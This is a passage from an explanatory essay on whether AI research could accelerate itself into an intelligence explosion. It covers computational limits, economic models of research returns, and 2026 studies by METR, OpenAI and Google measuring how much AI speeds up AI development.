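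Checking a proposed solution is easy, however. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Any fast method for 3-SAT would yield fast methods for everything in NP, and most experts believe that no such method exists, so that P ≠ NP. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the much stronger hypothesis that, for some constant c above zero, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case.

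On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the hypothesis, and Anthropic then published a refutation of its own. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm's running time is 2 raised to a power of about

*n × log log n / √(log n)*

multiplied by some constant. This exponent grows almost as fast as n, but not quite. Whatever value of c anyone picks, the exponent eventually falls below cn, and that is enough to refute the hypothesis. A stronger version, about conditions with more than three variables, fell with it.

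The gain is tiny compared with what P = NP would require. For a million variables, with the unknown constant set to one and logarithms to base 2, trying every combination takes 2 to the power 1,000,000 steps, and the formula gives about 2 to the power 967,000. A polynomial method that took n³ steps would need about 2 to the power 60. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for the shortest-tour problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

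Even the small gain never appears in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination on any input that would fit in a computer's memory. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's version and found that, even in a favourable case, it would beat the best existing methods only at about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

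Theorists had used the hypothesis to derive hundreds of other limits, and most of those survive with small changes. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose returning to an older, weaker assumption that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt made in 1990. It allows the exponent to fall slightly below the formula's length, L, but not to a smaller power of L, such as L⁰·⁹⁹. The new algorithms don't contradict this. Anyone who used the hypothesis to show that a problem was hopeless in practice can nearly always use the weaker assumption instead.

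But the episode does weaken a common reason for believing in such limits. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, published notes from two years earlier on why people believed certain problems were hard. He had two main reasons for believing P ≠ NP. Many people had looked for a fast method and failed, and such a method would also solve every other problem in NP, which he found more persuasive. Two other beliefs, about how quickly a computer can find three numbers that add up to zero and the shortest routes between all points in a network, rested only on failed searches, and AI refuted both in October 2026. People's failure to find a method is poor evidence that a superintelligence couldn't find one, so a sceptic needs proofs.

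AI has started to supply some of these as well. In November Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that experts had regarded it as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. The result shows that no formula-like procedure of polynomial size, using only addition and multiplication, can compute the permanent, a quantity defined for a square table of numbers. Ordinary computers can do more than add and multiply, so P versus NP remains open.

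Some problems provably need exponential time, whatever the answer to that question. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns found the method of proof in 1965. One such problem is to tell whether a given program, when run on its own code, will answer "yes" within 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the code. Running the program would settle this, but could take about 2ⁿ steps. If a much faster program could always tell, a programmer could alter it to give the opposite answer each time. Run on its own code, the altered program would answer "yes" exactly when it doesn't answer "yes", which is a contradiction, so the faster program cannot exist. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein showed that perfect play in chess, on boards of ever larger size, also needs exponential time, so no AI could discover a method that avoids it.

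### How much room there is above human ability

Deep Blue beat the world chess champion without playing perfectly, because it only had to play better than a person. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to the pinball argument, makes a similar point about planning. If chaos made good planning impossible, people couldn't plan well either, yet they manage to plan a great deal. On its wiki, AI Impacts frames the question in terms of skill ceilings, meaning the best that any mind could do at a task. If people are far below the ceiling on many important skills, they would be at a serious disadvantage against an AI.

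On some tasks, people already do as well as possible, or nearly so. One example is placing as few guards as possible at the junctions of a road network so that every road has a guard at one end or the other. A simple method is to pick any unguarded road, put guards at both ends, and repeat until every road is guarded. This never uses more than twice the minimum number of guards, since even the best arrangement needs at least one for each road picked. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that guaranteeing a noticeably better result is as hard as solving 3-SAT. If P ≠ NP, even a superintelligence could not offer a noticeably better guarantee in any reasonable time. So Walsh was right that approximate answers have limits too. But a guarantee has to cover the hardest possible network, and a clever planner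 can do much better on an ordinary road map.

Matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a neural network's computing time, also has a fairly low limit on how much it can be sped up. Multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n³ steps by the method taught in school. Google DeepMind had reduced the exponent to 2.37117 by August 2026, and OpenAI reduced it to 2.25 in October. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI then proved that 2.25 is the best possible for methods built from ordinary arithmetic. For tables with a million rows, lowering the exponent from 2.37117 to 2.25 cuts the number of steps by a factor of about five, before counting overheads. This doesn't cap AI progress, though, because a better-designed model can use fewer multiplications.

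A careful person can predict perhaps three bounces of a pinball, and no intelligence could predict more than twelve, but a machine that can steer the ball hardly needs the other nine. In the case of the falling apple, greater intelligence cannot help with questions that the data cannot settle, but it may help a great deal with those that the data can. Research mathematics gives some idea of how much, since OpenAI's AI settled 372 major open problems in a single release in October 2026, using evidence that had been available to everyone. It also failed on more than 90% of the problems it was given, as Fortnow notes, so difficulty still limited what it could do.

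A low limit on what any intelligence can predict or compute holds back an AI and its human rivals alike, so it is useful to anyone who can move a contest to tasks where it applies. However, it would stop an intelligence explosion only if it applied to AI research itself, and neither chaos, underdetermination nor computational complexity is known to set a low limit there.

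## An economic model of AI research that speeds itself up

AI research could slow down without reaching a fixed limit, because each improvement might take more work than the last. But an AI that does research also gets better at research as it improves. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger, and economists have begun to measure both.

### Eighteen times as many researchers

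The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives enough evidence that growth would keep accelerating for long. He expects growth to slow because good ideas become harder to find, because some part of the process will become a bottleneck, and because physics limits how far hardware can improve. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, for example at chess.

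The best evidence about ideas comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. For decades, the number of transistors on a computer chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. But Bloom and his colleagues estimated that by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

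The 18-fold increase is less discouraging for a self-improving system than it sounds. It is slightly more than four doublings of the workforce, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period, so each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of density. If every doubling of density had also doubled the number of researchers, effort would have grown much faster than the difficulty did. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give similar figures in their Forethought report for the price of computing, which has halved five to seven times for each doubling of total research spending.

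The wider economy has gotten much less from its research effort, which has grown faster than income per person. Nobody in this debate denies that returns to research diminish, but whether self-improvement would fade depends on how steeply they diminish in AI research.

Thorstad's point about linear gains depends on the choice of scale. As the philosopher Toby Ord explains in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a chess rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength, which determines the odds of winning. A program that gains the same number of rating points every year therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year. Its progress is linear when measured by rating but exponential when measured by odds, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

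### Doublings that lengthen or shorten

Eth and Davidson measure how steeply returns diminish with a single number, r. It is the number of times AI software doubles when the total research effort put into it to date doubles once. "Software" covers everything except the chips, including training methods and data. A doubling means the same chips produce twice as much useful thinking, either because each AI needs half the computing power or because each AI does the work of two.

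The model's simplest example assumes that AI does all AI research and the stock of chips stays fixed. At first the chips can run one AI, and each AI writes one research paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows because the workforce doubles each time but the work triples. If the second doubling had taken only three papers, two AIs would have finished it in a month and a half, and progress would have sped up.

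The general rule follows from the definition of r. To double the software once, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Twice as many AIs share that work, which halves the time:

*length of a doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × length of the doubling before*

At r = 1 every doubling takes equally long, and growth is exponential. At r = 0.7 each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, and at r = 1.4 about 0.82 times as long. If the first doubling takes three months, the three cases soon separate:

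| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 4.0 months | 3 months | 2.5 months |
| Third doubling | 5.4 months | 3 months | 2.0 months |
| Total for five doublings (32 times better) | 30 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| Total for ten doublings (about 1,000 times better) | 13 years | 2.5 years | 14 months |

At r = 1.4, the lengths form the infinite series 3 + 2.46 + 2.02 + ..., which adds up to 3 / (1 − 0.82), or about 17 months. The formula therefore implies that software would become infinitely good in the seventeenth month. Eth and Davidson don't believe this would happen, because r has to fall as software approaches the best that the chips allow. The formula could still describe a long stretch of progress before then.

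Progress can be fast for a while even if it eventually fades. Eth and Davidson think the first doubling might take only a month, since by then the chips could run the equivalent of millions of good researchers. If so, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year even at r = 0.7.

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of human research effort. For image recognition, the research group Epoch AI put r at 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for learning by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems. These studies leave out some kinds of improvement, such as new abilities, so Eth and Davidson raise their own estimate for AI software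 to between 1 and 4.

Eth and Davidson then lower the estimate to between 0.5 and 2, because all the data come from years when computing power was growing. Researchers could run more experiments each year, and at each new scale they could make the easy discoveries first. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers could do neither. Eth and Davidson chose the size of this correction by judgement rather than measurement, and the final range includes values well below and well above 1. They consider an explosion from software alone reasonably likely but not certain, and their numbers can't support a stronger conclusion.

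### Once round the loop

Eth and Davidson imagine a world in which AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) instead ask how strong the feedback from AI to AI research is now. Many arguments about this are partly about what "recursive self-improvement" means. METR (2026), the AI-testing organisation where Cunningham works, points out that some people apply the term to any such feedback, and others only to strong feedback.

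The economists therefore ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In this model, the explosion might not follow, because even fully automated research can run into steep diminishing returns.

The model consists of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. If 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries, for example, the elasticity is 0.5. The main loop runs from better algorithms to more capable AI, then to more research effort, and then back to better algorithms. Multiplying the elasticities along the loop shows how much of a small improvement comes back. Acceleration sustains itself if

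*effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research effort × return to research > 1*

If the value is above 1, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of more than 1%. Each round of improvement adds less than the one before if the value is below 1, and growth fades unless companies keep adding people and chips.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It plays the same role as r and already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Eth and Davidson in effect assume that the other two factors multiply to 1, since in their fully automated world doubling the software doubles the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues try to find out what those factors are today.

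The model's figure for the return to research is based on an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. Staff and computing power at the leading companies have also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1, which is within Eth and Davidson's range.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Judging from past models, training with 1% more computing power raises a model's score by about 0.065 points, and they assume that 1% better algorithms do the same. The choice of index doesn't affect the final result, because the index enters two of the three factors and cancels out.

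There are hardly any data on how capability affects research effort, so the economists calculate how large the effect would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself. If a 1% improvement in algorithms adds 0.065 points to a model's capability score, then each point must raise research productivity by about 15% for that improvement to raise research productivity by 1%. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart. By this measure, Anthropic would have reached self-sustaining acceleration if switching from the older model to the newer one had made its research about 15% more productive.

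The actual effect seems to have been smaller, at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A 9% gain per point, compounded over 16 points, is about fourfold.

At 9%, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 0.56%, which leads to another of 0.32%, and so on. Together with the first 1%, these gains add up to about 2.3%. On these figures, AI already more than doubles the eventual effect of each advance, but progress would still slow if companies stopped adding staff and chips.

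The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the recent figure is probably higher. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If, for example, productivity had doubled over the first 11 of the 16 points and doubled again over the last 5, the average would still be 9%, but the last 5 points would be worth 14% or 15% each, almost exactly the threshold.

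The threshold is uncertain too. The economists cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when it includes improvements made after the main stage of training. That would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7%, so the loop would already be strong enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Since the threshold could be this far off in either direction, the loop could already have passed it. The economists call their calculation very rough.

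Passing the threshold might also bring only a temporary burst of progress. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power in training, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power, training would become only twice as efficient. Similarly, if a program already gets 50% of the performance that a chip allows, improving the program can at most double its performance on that chip. AI probably helps most where results are easy to check, and those may be the parts of research that run out of improvements first. The acceleration could even stay within such tasks and have little effect on most of the economy.

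### A gap of two or a gap of ten

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, while the figures of 15% and 9% imply only about 1.7 times stronger. Naam links his chart of the loop's strength to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, so the estimates probably differ because of the numbers put into the model.

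The fourfold productivity gain is enough to account for it, but Cunningham and colleagues think the gain is very likely an overestimate. They also point out that research needs more than human labour, so making people four times as productive doesn't make research four times as fast. By one estimate they cite, researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. If people contribute a third of research effort, quadrupling their productivity multiplies the total by only about 1.6. That is 3% per point, and the loop would have to be five times stronger. If the engineers are only twice as productive, which is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the loop would have to be more than ten times stronger.

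With these more cautious inputs, the model gives almost exactly Naam's range. His figure is therefore probably the more accurate average for the period since early 2025, while 9% is close to the highest defensible one. Neither figure measures the loop's current strength, because the effect of each new model has been rising.

Older research on the trade-off between training an AI for longer and running it for longer implies that one more point of capability is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. How much this adds to research depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI. To reach the model's 15% threshold, that share would have to be at least half if a point is worth 30% more copies, and practically the whole budget if it is worth 15% more. AI companies publish almost nothing about this share, but it can't approach the whole budget while researchers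 also need chips for experiments.

Naam still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because he expects AI to be far superhuman by 2040 either way. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, also questions whether discussions of AI safety should centre on an explosion. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030, but Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, concedes that today's models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive. If people have to make up for what the models can't learn, human labour stays a bottleneck.

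### Thinking without experiments

Yudkowsky guessed that thinking 1,000 times as fast would speed up AI research only 50-fold. If the same relationship held at every scale, a 1% increase in thinking would raise research effort by about 0.57%. Acceleration would then sustain itself only if r were above about 1.8, which is higher than the 1.4 for image recognition. With an r of 1.4, progress would still jump to many times its old pace before gradually slowing down, so a fast takeoff doesn't require self-sustaining acceleration.

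His guess assumes a constant trade-off between thinking and experimental compute, the computing power used to try out ideas. The trade-off could be much better or much worse. Economists describe it with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above 1, more thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments, perhaps because better researchers choose better experiments. If it is below 1, a fixed number of chips caps research effort, however many AIs are thinking.

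Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Whitfill and Wu found that the companies shifted strongly towards computing, as would be expected if the two inputs can easily replace each other. Their estimate of the elasticity was 2.58. At that value, a fixed stock of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion, provided the returns to research were high enough.

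Whitfill and Wu then considered that researchers may need to test their ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, in which case each experiment takes more computing power as the best models grow. When they counted the number of these large experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking without extra experiments achieves nothing. An explosion on fixed chips would then require discoveries to get so much easier as software improved that human researchers alone could have set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

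The data aren't good enough to decide between the two estimates. There are only 27 yearly observations, and none directly measures research computing. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments a company could run constant, although the second estimate depends on that number. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If the true proportions changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

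There is still some reason to take the pessimistic estimate seriously. Accounting for the size of the best models completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. On the other hand, Eth and Davidson list several ways to get more from the same chips. AIs could find mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it once the result is clear, or work on improvements that don't need large experiments. Better algorithms would also reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

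Whitfill and Wu's model raises a problem for that last suggestion. Better algorithms improve the experiments and the best models by the same proportion, so they don't increase the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its best models. Small experiments can help. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But if AIs extrapolate from small experiments only as well as people do, the gain happens once and the ceiling remains. To keep raising it, each generation of AI would have to learn more from small experiments than the last. AI companies could test this by giving teams different amounts of AI labour and computing power, but the experiment would be expensive.

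A fixed stock of chips could also make new algorithms less useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models (about 2.5 times a year) than for small ones (about 1.5 times a year). Some of the best ideas may therefore help only with more computing power than researchers had when they found them. In an extreme version, software would improve until the chips could not benefit from anything better, and capability would level off until more chips arrived.

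### How short a cycle can get

Even with enough chips for experiments, the largest training runs last for months, and a better AI can't help with research until its training has finished. Eth and Davidson reply that AI companies could use part of each advance to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times more efficient, a company could train a model with ten times the effective computing power in a third of the time. If every run were somewhat shorter than the last, training would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

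Ord shows how much depends on that condition. Some economists use "intelligence explosion" only for growth that becomes vertical, meaning that capability approaches infinity by a definite date, as software does after 17 months when r = 1.4. The usual equations produce this easily because they treat improvement as continuous, as though every small gain went straight back into research. But improvements come in steps, and each round of improvement takes what Ord calls a generation time. If generation times can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so capability can't become infinite by any date, however large the steps are.

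Vertical growth therefore requires generation times to shrink quickly towards zero. If generations took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length would still grow without limit, and growth would never become vertical. If the first took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years, and even a fixed improvement in each generation would be enough for vertical growth.

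Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink indefinitely. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those gains should soon run out unless the model itself changes. A better way of training a model takes months to develop, and a new method of making chips can take decades. He thinks growth could plausibly accelerate while AI replaces slow human steps in research, settle into a fast exponential once the cycle can get no shorter, and finally level off.

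This is a good argument against literally vertical growth, but not against a fast takeoff. Suppose each cycle takes three months and multiplies AI's capability, first by two, then by four, then by 16, with the factor squared each time. After 15 months, AI would be about two billion times as capable on whatever scale we were using, although its growth would never be vertical.

Ord's analysis also implies that measurements like those of Cunningham and colleagues can't settle whether growth will ever become vertical. That depends on how returns behave over the whole course of the growth, and researchers can only measure the part that has already happened. An elasticity above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 is some evidence against it. But the elasticity can change later, so Ord recommends that AI companies also report how long their development cycles take.

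The length of the cycle plays a similar role in a separate model, from Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics. Here the number measures how much a small gain in AI speeds up later research, relative to how much harder that research has become. When it is above 1, gains multiply from one cycle to the next. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a small gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however much money or computing power a company adds. The number can fall back below 1 as research gets harder, which would end the acceleration.

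Burtsev's model also shows why measurements at a single company could mislead. Companies learn from each other's papers, products and former employees. Suppose a gain at either of two companies leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large at the same company and one 0.5 times as large at the other. Neither company could sustain acceleration alone, but with both, each gain would lead to further gains 1.1 times as large in total. Near the threshold, the acceleration would at first look like ordinary fast progress, so the field could begin to accelerate by itself before anyone noticed.

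Progress could still be fast without self-sustaining acceleration. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times as fast but never speeds it up further. Each year would then bring as much progress as a decade did before, and governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

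## What studies inside AI companies found in 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI companies released some of the data that Cunningham and colleagues had lacked. METR examined Anthropic from the inside, and OpenAI and Google each described their own research.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on training, staff numbers, AI use and benchmark scores, including the scores of unreleased models. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure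 were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's claim is narrower, because it rests mostly on tasks with clear answers, and METR doesn't know how closely progress on such tasks matches progress on messier work.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

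Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the comparison would miss some real progress.

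The result also depends on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Adding the unreleased models makes a single jump hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. This matters for forecasts because progress would return to its old rate after a single jump.

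METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check this reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers move faster.

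The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, both of which are needed to judge whether the acceleration can sustain itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is important because most sceptics of fast self-improvement base their case on bottlenecks, but the public cannot check it.

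There are reasons for and against trusting METR here. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also admits that criticising redactions could cost it future access to companies. But it has criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

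Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

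The uncertainty was too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### How much faster the researchers would have to work

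Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup for the people doing the research. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

AI improves through more training compute and better algorithms. If the growth of training compute did not speed up, algorithms have to account for all of the extra progress. Cunningham and colleagues use round figures in which each triples every year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold gain. Compute still contributes only a factor of three, so algorithms have to contribute a factor of 27, which is three years of progress at their old rate. Cotra estimates that algorithms have to advance about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

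Better algorithms in turn depend on experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, and experimental compute grows no faster than before, progress rises only with the square root of labour:

*speedup in labour = (speedup in algorithms)²*

A threefold speedup in algorithms therefore needs a ninefold speedup in labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises the figure to perhaps tenfold, which would be equivalent to every researcher at Anthropic working ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speedup of about twelvefold.

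Squaring the algorithmic speedup to get the labour speedup makes the result very sensitive to METR's estimate. On the same assumptions, if overall progress is 1.4 times as fast as before, algorithms have to advance 1.8 times as fast, and labour needs a speedup of only about 3.2. If progress did double, but AI caused just 80% of the increase, AI needs to speed up labour about sevenfold rather than ninefold. METR's findings are therefore compatible with a labour speedup of about three to ten times, even if the square-root rule holds.

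Other evidence on productivity mostly favours the lower end. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa tried several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents alone more than doubled what a researcher could do. This assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, but AI may write more lines for the same job. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

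In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Doing a task much faster can add little value if the task was never very important, or if the worker would not have done it without AI.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a demanding definition of a fourfold speedup, under which Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a speedup that large very unlikely. If that is right, either much of the measured acceleration came from something other than AI, or labour matters more in research than Cotra's calculation assumes.

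### OpenAI's count of finished tasks

OpenAI has mostly measured what its researchers hand over to AI agents. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked.

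These hours measure effort, as does spending, and an agent can use a lot of both without achieving anything. In August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled *The jagged frontier*, put the figure at $2,400 in October. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers used as much as $23,000 a day.

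Success rates are more informative. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished a task without human help:

| Work that would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

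Success is hard to define in much of research. For the September figures, OpenAI had an AI system classify the outcomes and left out sessions with uncertain outcomes. Those were probably often the tasks that needed the most judgement, so leaving them out may make the agents' success rate look too high. But researchers also hand over harder work as agents improve, which lowers the success rate. The rise since March is therefore good evidence that the agents improved, though the exact percentages are less informative.

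People still did a lot of steering. In the six months before the September report, someone stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning still made up very little of what agents wrote. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these figures suggest, because the tasks AI does worst will take up more of researchers' time and become bottlenecks.

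It also expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink, and an episode in August suggests that chips were already scarce. OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its Astra model because it worried that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The following week, the chips assigned to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity, evidently because researchers had plenty of other experiments waiting.

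By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google, although some components of the research were being automated while people remained involved. This doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's estimate for Anthropic. The companies may differ, and "end-to-end" sets a higher bar than benchmark scores, since AI can speed up many steps in developing a model without speeding up the slowest one.

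### Choosing which experiments to run

If experiments are the scarce input, AI could help most by choosing better ones, a skill researchers call "taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested designed the experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while the same coding agent always did the programming, so differences in coding skill could not affect the outcome.

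Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. For a company with a fixed stock of chips, that gain would be like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. Under the square-root rule in Cotra's calculation, that alone would make algorithms advance about 1.5 times as fast.

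This is stronger evidence against the bottleneck objection than a rise in the amount of code, because it concerns the input that chips limit. Still, it covers only eight tasks, all with results that could be scored, and a company's most important choices are about training runs that last months and cost far more than any test could.

Models do worse when nobody has said what a good result would be. Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's best-known measurement, the length of the tasks that AI can complete, judged by how long they take people. That length has recently doubled about every four months. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks.

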